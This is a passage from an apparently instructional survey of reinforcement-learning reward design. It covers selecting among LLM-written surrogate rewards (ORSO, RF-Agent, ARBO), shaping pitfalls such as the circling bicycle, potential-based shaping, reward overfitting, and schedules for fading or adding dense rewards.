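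ORSO can use various rules for choosing the next candidate. The one that did best on average, D³RB, keeps three numbers for each candidate i: the number of rounds it has trained (nᵢ), its average task score over those rounds (uᵢ), and a coefficient dᵢ. The product dᵢ√nᵢ estimates how much score the candidate has lost so far compared with an optimal policy. The procedure is:

1. Generate K candidate surrogates. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote them as code, and ORSO discarded any that crashed or gave infinite or undefined values.
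2. Start a separate policy for each candidate, with the same small coefficient.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest dᵢ√nᵢ.
4. Train its policy on its own surrogate for one round, which was a hundredth of a normal training run.
5. Measure the policy by the task metric and update uᵢ.
6. Double dᵢ if the candidate is doing worse than its coefficient allows, which is the case when

   uᵢ + dᵢ/√nᵢ + eᵢ < the highest value of uⱼ − eⱼ over all candidates j

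Here e is an allowance for noise that shrinks as a candidate gets more rounds.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out, then return the policy with the best task score and its surrogate.

Step 3 keeps dᵢ√nᵢ roughly equal across candidates, so each candidate's share of the rounds is proportional to 1/dᵢ². A candidate with twice another's coefficient gets about a quarter as many rounds. If three candidates have coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, they get about 76, 19 and 5 of every 100 rounds.

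If the first set contains no good surrogate, dividing the training time differently won't help. ORSO therefore replaces the whole set once one candidate has trained for the length of a normal run, or if all the candidates are far behind the best policy from earlier sets. GPT-4 writes half of the new set by revising the best surrogate so far and the other half from scratch, and all the policies then start again.

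Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated control tasks, with budgets equal to 5, 10 or 15 normal training runs. They compared it with training every candidate to the end, as Eureka does. With the largest budget, ORSO's task reward was 56% higher on average.

The often-quoted figure of eight times less computation is the top of a range. ORSO on one processor matched the performance of human-written rewards about as quickly as the simpler method did on up to eight processors. These times are estimates based on the length of one training iteration.

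The ORSO paper also tests whether ORSO picks good surrogates from a large set. On Ant, ORSO had 96 candidates and a budget of 15 normal runs, or about 16 rounds per candidate if divided evenly. Training a policy on every candidate, with five seeds each, showed that the best scored 10.24 and many scored below 5. ORSO's choices in different runs included the best candidate and others that scored 9.77 and 9.55.

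### When the best surrogate starts slowly

ORSO's main guarantee assumes that one candidate always has a total task score at least as high as any other candidate's after the same number of rounds, and that this candidate's average score never falls. Under this assumption, the guarantee depends on the candidate's current performance rather than its worst period. A slow start therefore does little harm if the other candidates start no faster.

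The assumption fails if another candidate is ahead early on. The opening illustration in *ORSO* shows such a case, where one surrogate leads at first and then levels off below another. An older guarantee for D³RB still applies, but it is weaker because it depends on the square of the best candidate's worst coefficient.

Suppose surrogate A gives a task score of 0.5 in every round, while surrogate B gives 0 for 20 rounds and 1 after that. Both coefficients start at 1, and the noise allowance is small enough to ignore:

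- After 5 rounds, B fails the test, because 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 is less than 0.5. Its coefficient doubles to 2, and it now gets about one round for every four that A gets.
- After 17 rounds, B fails again, because 2/√17 ≈ 0.49. Its coefficient doubles to 4, and D³RB will not choose it again until A has had about 272 rounds.
- When A reaches 100 rounds, ORSO replaces the whole set. B's policy is lost four rounds before its first good score.

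Without the replacement step, D³RB would eventually return to B. A researcher who expects slow starters can give every candidate a minimum number of rounds before its coefficient may double, and can use past runs on similar tasks to choose that minimum. The Capture the Flag agents similarly had 1,000 games before their next change.

Choosing candidates more randomly also protects slow starters. Exp3, a rule that keeps giving every candidate some chance of being chosen, came a close second to D³RB on average, but with 96 candidates it spent too much of the budget exploring.

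### Reward searches from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly keep the two levels and change how the outer loop proposes new surrogates. *R²E* (2026), for example, keeps a pool of surrogates written by a language model and replaces the worst one after each round of training. It uses the task metric only to choose which surrogate to replace and hides the metric from the agents.

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges candidate surrogates in a tree, with each new one branching off an earlier one. Its scores are scaled so that training on the task metric itself scores 0 and training on a human-written reward scores 1. When the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote the surrogates, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 on seven tasks and Eureka averaged 0.63.

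A later comparison put the two methods in the opposite order. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, gave six search methods the same language model (MiniMax-M2.7) and the same budget of 128 candidates on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Training on success alone | 1.4% |
| R* | 64.0% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% |
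| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ARBO (their own method) | 91.8% |

The two studies used different language models, budgets and tasks, any of which could explain the reversal. In ARBO, a language-model agent reads the full record of earlier candidates, including scores, training curves and error messages, before writing new ones. It can't edit the scores or run the evaluation. ARBO's advantage was largest where feedback was sparse. On a power-grid task, its final score was 2.9 times the average of the other methods. On traffic signals, which gave feedback at every step, it scored slightly below their average.

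Scores like these are somewhat too high because each is the best result of a search. If 128 candidates all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 100 test episodes, the best will score about 63% by luck. Retesting the winner on new episodes removes this error, and retraining it with new seeds also shows whether its surrogate works reliably. The bias is far too small to explain the gap between 1.4% and 91.8%, but it could change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

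An outer loop can also select surrogates that suit only the problems used for selection. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a model to propose rewards for language-model agents and scores each proposal on a validation set. On household tasks and two mathematics benchmarks, performance on separate test problems rose along with the validation scores, so there was no sign of this overfitting. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies in one set of environments and chooses the reward weights by validation score, aiming for policies that also work in other environments.

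Other methods adjust the surrogate continuously instead of choosing among finished candidates. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward shaping as a bi-level problem in which the outer level adjusts the extra reward to improve the resulting policy's return under the original reward. Bahrpeyma reviews a 2020 method that learns how much weight to give a surrogate in this way. The method could ignore harmful surrogates and make some unhelpful ones useful.

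### Before any agent succeeds

The outer loop has nothing to select on until at least one agent has a task metric above zero. In ORSO, if every task score is zero, the left side of the test is positive and the right side is zero or less. No coefficient doubles, so ORSO gives the candidates equal time and saves nothing. In Capture the Flag, if no agent captures a flag, every game is a draw and all the ratings stay equal. Methods that follow the gradient of the task return get no gradient when every return is zero.

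A search can find a surrogate that works even when agents trained directly on the task metric fail. In the comparison by Li, Tan and Wang, training on success alone gave a success rate of 0.00 on five of the ten tasks, but for each of these tasks some searches found surrogates that worked. On one of the catching tasks, however, R* never found a surrogate that led to any success, while the other five methods reached success rates between 37% and 60%.

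Until the first success, researchers have to rank agents by a progress score. They should use the same frozen score for every agent, and none of the agents should have trained on it. It is safer to drop only agents that have clearly stalled, and to keep at least one agent for each type of surrogate. Trying new and more varied surrogates may be a better use of the budget than training longer on the existing ones. Researchers can also start some test episodes close to the goal, where agents may succeed sooner, and use the success rate there as another progress score.

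Gao and colleagues build a substitute score into their search, because early surrogates for hard tasks often lead to success rates near zero. They ask the language model how likely each surrogate is to produce an expert policy. The search then chooses which branch to extend by adding up

(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ × (exploration bonus + model's estimate)

Here Q summarises the task scores of a surrogate and its descendants, and the exploration bonus is larger for branches that the search has rarely visited. The weight λ falls steadily during the search, so selection depends increasingly on the task scores.

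### When to hand over to the task metric

A fixed schedule like this one can switch to the task metric too early, because λ falls even if no agent has succeeded yet. It is safer to base the switch on the number of successes. Suppose two agents each get the same number of test episodes and succeed rarely. If they are equally good, each success is equally likely to come from either one. The probability of a 5–0 split in either direction is then 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 6%, and the probability of a 6–0 split is about 3%. At the usual 5% level, the task metric therefore can't distinguish two agents until they have at least six successes between them.

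The handover can happen for some agents before others. Suppose a researcher tests eight agents for 200 episodes each and wants to keep four. One agent succeeds 9 times, another 7 times, a third twice, and the other five never succeed. The first two are clearly ahead of the five with no successes, so both should stay. The third is not clearly ahead of those five, so the progress score can decide which two of the remaining six to keep.

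This test compares individual agents. Choosing between surrogates still takes several seeds of each.

Once the task metric can separate the agents near the cut-off, the researcher should select on that metric alone. The researcher can keep logging the progress score to find out why an agent is stuck, but should no longer keep an agent with a clearly lower success rate because its progress score is high.

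The handover is also the first chance to compare the progress score with the agents' success rates on the task. If the two rank the agents very differently, the earlier cuts were probably unreliable. Researchers should therefore save the agents they drop, so that they can resume training some of them.

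## How a surrogate biases the agent, and ways to limit it

Selecting agents on the task metric keeps a misleading surrogate return out of the final choice, but every agent in the pool has still trained on a surrogate. Three things can go wrong, each with its own symptom:

| What goes wrong | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|
| The surrogate makes a different policy optimal | The surrogate return keeps rising while the success rate stays flat or falls |
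| The optimal policy stays the same, but learning settles on a worse one | Both curves level off early, often in some seeds and not in others |
| The researcher picks the agent that happens to suit the surrogate | The order of the agents changes under another surrogate |

A changed optimum and a stuck agent can look alike on a plot because the success rate stops improving in both cases. To tell them apart, the researcher can calculate the surrogate return of a policy that solves the task, such as a script or a human operator, using the same discounting and time limit as in training. If that return is higher than the trained agent's, the agent has failed to find behaviour that the surrogate rewards more, so the problem is in learning. If it is lower, the surrogate rewards a failing agent more than at least one successful policy, and longer training is unlikely to help. In the earlier example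 of the wall and the door, the agent stuck at the wall had the higher return, so the problem was the reward.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known surrogate that changed the optimal policy is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). Their agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen quotes, the agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point.

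Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle of radius R, and the goal is far away compared with the size of the circle, it gets 2R metres closer on one half of each loop and 2R metres further away on the other, so each loop earns 2R points. That is 40 points for a radius of 20 metres and 100 points for 50 metres. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, but the agent can match that with 25 of the smaller loops or 10 of the larger ones, then keep circling to earn more.

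The agent earns about 0.32 points per metre when circling (2R divided by 2πR), compared with 1 when riding straight. Circling therefore earns more in total than the straight ride only after about 3,100 metres, whatever the radius, so the reward would favour reaching the goal in short episodes but favours circling in long ones.

Klassen gives a smaller version with four states in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between the states earns −1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. A bonus of 3 for each forward move between the states raises its reward to +2, while a backward move still earns −1. An agent that goes straight to the goal collects 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points, but each step back and forward again adds 1 point, so without discounting the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

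Discounting can hide the fault. For an agent in the state next to the goal, going back and forth forever is worth

(−1 + 2γ) / (1 − γ²)

which is about 49 at γ = 0.99 and about 499 at γ = 0.999, while entering the goal is worth 100. The bonus leaves the goal as the better choice until γ reaches about 0.995. A researcher who checks a surrogate at one discount factor should check it again before raising it.

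A potential removes the gain from looping because moving backward subtracts the reward that moving forward added. In Klassen's example, the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. A forward move still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Together they earn −2, the same as two moves without shaping. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, and each loop would then earn 2R − 2R = 0 (ignoring discounting). The reward loop in early versions of MineRL also let agents collect points without making progress.

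Surrogates learned from data can have the same kind of gaps, but they are harder to see. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can be accurate on its data and still produce a policy that does badly, mainly because the policy moves to situations that were rare in the data. Suppose a learned reward is correct except in one state, where it is 1 point too high, and that state accounts for one in a thousand recorded steps. The average error on the data is 0.001, but an agent that learns to stay in that state gets the full error of 1 on every step.

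### Three rewards for the same robot arm

The comparison by Vasan and colleagues shows the other way of ending up with a poor policy, in which the agent does badly even by the standard of its own reward. Their simulated arm had to bring its fingertip to a large target in "Reacher-Easy" and a small one in "Reacher-Hard". They trained agents with the same algorithm (SAC) and the same settings on three rewards:

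| Reward | Points per step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | +1 inside the target, minus the distance to it elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost at rest |

If a minimum-time agent runs out of time, it receives a penalty and the arm moves to a new starting position, but the target stays where it is and the episode continues. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps gets a return of −385.

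The minimum-time agents learned more slowly than the guiding agents but eventually reached the target two to three times as fast. The contact agents learned only a little more slowly than the guiding agents. In the final tests, on 500 episodes of 5,000 steps, the minimum-time policies also stayed inside the target more than 500 steps longer per episode.

Vasan and colleagues also scored each kind of agent on the other kinds' rewards throughout training. The minimum-time agents did about as well as the guiding agents on the guiding reward in Reacher-Easy, and better in Reacher-Hard. They also beat the contact agents on the contact reward. But the guiding and contact agents did poorly on the minimum-time task, where they struggled to bring the arm to rest.

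The result on Reacher-Hard means that the minimum-time policies earned more guiding reward than the policies trained with it. The guiding agents had therefore settled on policies short of that reward's optimum, and the optimum itself was not the main problem. On Reacher-Easy, the policies earned nearly the same guiding reward. If one arm reaches the target after 20 steps and another after 60, and both then stay there, they collect about 980 and 940 points over 1,000 steps. The second arm takes three times as long but earns only about 4% less.

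Episode length may explain part of the difference. An arm that reaches its target after 60 of 1,000 steps spends the other 94% of the episode sitting in the target. A minimum-time agent starts a new attempt as soon as it succeeds, so it gets far more practice at reaching the target, which is what the speed test measures. Training on the guiding reward with episodes that end at the target would help separate the effect of episode length from the effect of the reward.

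The advantage was smaller on two real robot arms, a UR5 and a Franka. Their guiding reward came from the camera image and was higher when the target filled more of the centre. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster and kept the target in view for longer.

Other work also finds that dense rewards speed up learning, but it doesn't always find that they lead to worse results. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One reward depended on the direction and size of each turn, and the other was −1 per step; both gave +100 at the target. Over five runs with each reward, the agents with the sparser one learned more slowly but ended up equally good. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes CaRL, a driving system trained mainly on completing the route, with traffic violations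 ending the episode or bringing heavy penalties. It could do better on detailed driving scores than agents trained directly on those scores.

The arm experiment shows the risk of choosing early between agents trained on different rewards by how fast they learn. Successive halving across all the agents could have stopped every minimum-time run. It is safer to apply successive halving separately within each reward and compare the survivors by the task metric once their learning curves have levelled off. This takes more compute because at least one run per reward has to continue for a long time. The experiment does not show whether the fastest learner among agents with the same reward also ends up best.

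### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A surrogate may work well only for the algorithm and settings the researcher used while writing it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) called this overfitting and measured it in a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 10% on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

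A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the task metric summed over all of training. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. To compare algorithms, they used 107 functions that human experts had written.

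They measured agreement by Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.10 means that they agree on 55% of pairs:

| Change between the two rankings | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
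| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO or A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to 0.13 | 46% to 57% |

Two settings of the same algorithm produced the same ranking of two reward functions only slightly more often than chance. One function gave +0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs at each discount factor, agents trained on it were fed for an average of about 94,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

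Chance exaggerates some of these contrasts. In ten runs each, one function averaged 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, it averaged about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still significant but roughly half as large, as one would expect for an example chosen because it was extreme. Noise also lowers the correlations in the table, so the true agreement between settings is probably somewhat higher.

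If a researcher tunes a surrogate with algorithm A and then uses it to compare A with B, A starts with an advantage. Similarly, when a researcher tests whether a component of an algorithm is useful, removing it may lower the score only because the surrogate was tuned with that component in place.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Nearly all (97%) added rewards beyond the task metric, although every available algorithm could learn without them. In the experiments on the 107 functions, the task metric itself was the best reward for both PPO and A2C.

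In the hardest layout, with food and water in opposite corners, 53% of the submitted rewards made the wrong policy optimal. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and +1 for neither. This ranking of the states is sensible, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps, up to 60 points over an episode, without ever eating. Most participants (83%) reasoned about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

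The study also reports that 68% of participants (15 of 22) overfitted their reward. That figure may be too high. It counts anyone who had tried another reward that beat their final choice by 20,000 fed steps (out of a maximum of 1 million) on at least one of three standard algorithms. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size, since the DDQN average above moved by more than 90,000 between two sets of runs.

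A researcher can limit bias in the comparison in two main ways. One is to tune the surrogate separately for each algorithm, with the same budget. The other is to compare the algorithms on several surrogates, as with the generated rewards discussed earlier, and report how often the algorithms' ranking changes. Comparing two algorithms with ten seeds each takes 20 runs on one surrogate and 60 on three. The evidence for using several surrogates comes from one grid world, but the large effect of reward choice on DoorKey, described earlier, also supports it.

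### Fading the surrogate out or dropping it

Logging a surrogate reward without training on it can't bias the agent, but it doesn't help the agent learn. If the agent needs that help early on, the researcher can train on the surrogate first and remove it later.

*CompetEvo* (2024) does this for agents that fight each other in pairs. The winner gets a large reward at the end of each fight, and denser rewards teach basic skills before that. A weight κ shifts training from the dense rewards to the result of the fight. A simple schedule for such a weight is

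reward = κ × surrogate + (1 − κ) × environment reward, with κ = 1 − t/T until step T and 0 afterwards

In *CompetEvo*, the dense rewards usually disappear halfway through training or at the end. If they disappear only at the end, the agent never trains on the result of the fight alone, and a policy that exploits the dense rewards has little time to change.

Fading out the surrogate stops it from changing which policy is optimal. It helps less if the agent is already stuck, because the remaining reward may be zero for all behavior similar to what the agent does now. The best evidence for switching from a surrogate to the true reward is the Manufactoria experiment by Sun and colleagues. Only the model that switched from partial credit to pass-or-fail reward learned to solve the puzzles, and only after a long stretch with very few successes.

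The switch can also damage what the agent has learned. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) reports that changing the reward midway through training could destabilise learning in teams of StarCraft agents, especially with algorithms that rely on value estimates. A likely reason is the change of scale. If a surrogate gives up to 20 points per battle and a win gives 1, all the agent's estimates are far too high after the switch, and it has to relearn them while acting on them. With a potential-based surrogate, the researcher can correct the estimates by adding Φ(s) to each. With other surrogates, it may help to freeze the policy for a while and update only the estimates.

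A researcher who has already chosen an agent can apply the same idea by training that agent further on the environment reward alone. This takes less compute than fading the surrogate out for every candidate, but it works only if the agent already succeeds sometimes. The researcher should save a copy of the agent first and compare the two versions on the task metric. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 75% one takes about 150 episodes per version, according to the formula for two proportions.

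Training a new agent from scratch on only the environment reward is a stricter check. If the agent succeeds, the researcher has a policy that the surrogate never influenced. In many sparse-reward tasks, however, the agent will fail because the reward is too sparse to learn from, which is why the surrogate was needed.

### Training a separate policy on the surrogate

The researcher can give each reward its own policy instead of mixing the two rewards. *Learning by Playing* (2018) introduced an early version for robots, called Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X). It learns policies for auxiliary tasks alongside the policy for the main task, whose reward is 1 close to the goal and 0 elsewhere. The auxiliary policies explore, and the main policy never has to maximise the auxiliary rewards.

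The method of Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, called MATE, adds a controller. With one surrogate, each agent has three policies:

1. One policy learns to maximise the surrogate.
2. Another learns to maximise the environment reward.
3. The controller decides at each step which of those two policies acts, and it learns from the environment reward.

The policies share all their experience, so if the surrogate policy happens to win, the others can learn from that win. If the surrogate policy is useless, the controller can stop choosing it.

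One test of MATE used a StarCraft map with three marines, where the environment reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The surrogate rewards damage to the enemy but not staying alive. Agents trained on the surrogate, either alone or added to the environment reward, won about half their battles. Agents trained only on the environment reward did not learn a good policy. MATE won close to 100% of battles with both algorithms tested. IRAT, an earlier method that also keeps separate policies and limits how far they differ, did as well with the one algorithm it was tested on.

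These win rates suggest that the damage reward had changed the optimum, since adding the true reward to it did not help, but the evidence comes from a single map. With m surrogates, MATE has to train m + 2 policies for each agent. Algorithms such as PPO, which normally learn only from the current policy's own actions, also need a correction before they can use experience from the other policies. The controller has no basis for choosing a policy until one of them has won a battle, so MATE does not make early comparison by the task metric any easier.

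Khanzada and Kwon go further and discard the helper's policy. In a driving simulator, they first train a teacher on a dense reward that uses information such as lane position and time to collision. The teacher learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the situation will change after each action. A student then learns its own world model, with training that keeps it close to the teacher's. The student learns to drive from scratch on a sparse reward for success or failure, without copying the teacher's actions or value estimates.

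On routes that neither had seen, the students' success rate at lane following was about 23% higher than the teachers' in relative terms, and at overtaking it was up to 27 times as high. Success cannot exceed 100%, so the teacher in the 27-fold comparison must have succeeded less than 4% of the time. On the training routes, the students were nearly perfect at overtaking. They also did better than agents that trained on the sparse reward without a teacher. The method requires two training runs instead of one, and an algorithm that uses a world model.

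In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization For Sparse-reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) use several exploration bonuses to construct a more informative update for a policy whose objective is still the environment reward. They do this to try to avoid training helper policies in advance.

### Limiting the surrogate's influence

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) keeps a single reward that mixes the task reward with a novelty bonus, but adjusts the balance between them during training. Novelty bonuses help in some Atari games and do harm in others. With the RND bonus, an agent does much better on Montezuma's Revenge and much worse on James Bond. In the paper's illustration, an agent walks along an unexplored corridor to collect novelty bonuses while easy task rewards lie in another direction.

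Their method, EIPO, requires the agent trained on the mixed reward to earn as much environment reward as the best agent trained on the environment reward alone. Nobody knows that best value in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy to estimate it. The mixed policy maximises

(1 + α) × environment reward + novelty bonus

and after each round of training the method updates α:

α ← α − β × (environment return of the mixed policy − environment return of the other policy)

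where β is a step size. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.1, the mixed policy earns 3 points from the environment and the other policy earns 5. Then α rises by 0.2, and the weight on the environment reward goes from 1.5 to 1.7. If the mixed policy is ahead instead, α falls and novelty counts for more.

EIPO matched the better of the two ordinary methods on both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, and the paper reports consistent gains across 61 Atari games. The method should work with other kinds of surrogate, but the main experiments use RND.

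The protection depends on how well the second policy performs. If neither policy has ever earned a reward, the difference is zero, α does not change, and the agent keeps following the bonus. This helps exploration but does not protect against a misleading surrogate. If the second policy is stuck, the mixed policy only has to match a poor result. EIPO is also more complex than a fixed weight. It trains the two policies in turn, estimates each one's return from the other's experience, and adds objectives to stop them from interfering in the network they share. Switching between them at every step made the results worse, so EIPO switches only when the current stage stops improving.

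As with a fading surrogate, two agents may be training on different mixtures at the same time, so their mixed returns cannot rank them.

### Starting sparse and ending dense

*From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends the opposite of fading out the surrogate. Its agents train first on the sparse reward alone and get a dense one later, as toddlers explore freely before pursuing goals. The idea comes from *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which required the change in reward to preserve the optimal policies. Both papers therefore use a potential based on the distance to the goal as the dense part.

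The 2025 experiments switched rewards after about one, two or three twelfths of training, with at least six runs per condition. These are some of the average scores, with the three switching times in that order:

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7 / 63.4 / 168.9 | 140.8 / 130.6 / 142.4 |
| CartPole with a target | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 / 14.6 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 0.4 / 1.0 |
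| UR5 arm | 0.0 | 64.2 | 65.5 / 65.7 / 94.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 / 21.9 / 25.8 | 16.1 / 17.2 / 17.6 |

Starting with the sparse reward and then switching to the dense one beat using the dense reward alone in 18 of 21 combinations of test and switching time, counting three more tests in another maze. Several of the margins are tiny, and the best switching time varied by task. Comparing the best of three switching times with a single dense baseline also favours the new method. On LunarLander, one switching time gave a much lower average than the dense reward, with enormous variation between runs. The clearest gain is on the UR5 arm, where switching after a quarter of training raised the score from 64.2 to 94.2.

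It is not obvious why a sparse phase should help on the UR5, since agents with only the sparse reward scored zero there. Park, Yang and colleagues suggest that free exploration gives the network a better starting point, and in the mazes their agents did take more varied routes during that phase. They also argue that the method finds "wide minima", solutions that change little when the network's weights change slightly. The UR5 results don't fit this explanation well, because the failed sparse-only agents had a lower average sharpness (0.09) than the best agents (0.61). A simpler possibility is that the sparse phase fills the agent's memory with varied experience. A good test would be to have agents act at random for the same period before getting the dense reward.

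The results for "dense, then sparse" mostly concern switching too early, so they are weaker evidence against fading out than they appear. On the UR5, the dense phase lasted at most a quarter of training, and the rest used the sparse reward, from which agents learned nothing when it was used alone. Either the arm had not yet learned to reach the target before the switch, or it lost the skill afterwards. Sun and colleagues switched only after the share of tests passed had levelled off, and their model eventually succeeded. Waiting for regular successes before switching should be safer than either schedule, though none of these experiments tested that rule directly.

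The two orders also solve different problems. Fading out is for surrogates that may have changed the optimal policy, such as a reward for approaching a goal with no penalty for retreating. With these, the last stage of training should use the environment reward so that the agent doesn't end up training on the wrong objective. A potential-based reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so it doesn't have to be removed, and the researcher can choose its timing purely for its effect on learning. In that case, a short phase at the start with only the sparse reward is worth trying.

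Starting with only the sparse reward makes it harder to rank agents early. Agents that switch to a dense reward after a quarter of training may all score zero until then, while agents with a dense reward from the start are already improving. If a researcher had stopped the lower-scoring half of the UR5 runs after a tenth of training, they would probably have stopped the agents that later scored 94.2. Researchers should therefore wait until well after the switch to stop any agents, and each time they do, they should compare agents that have had the dense reward for the same number of steps.
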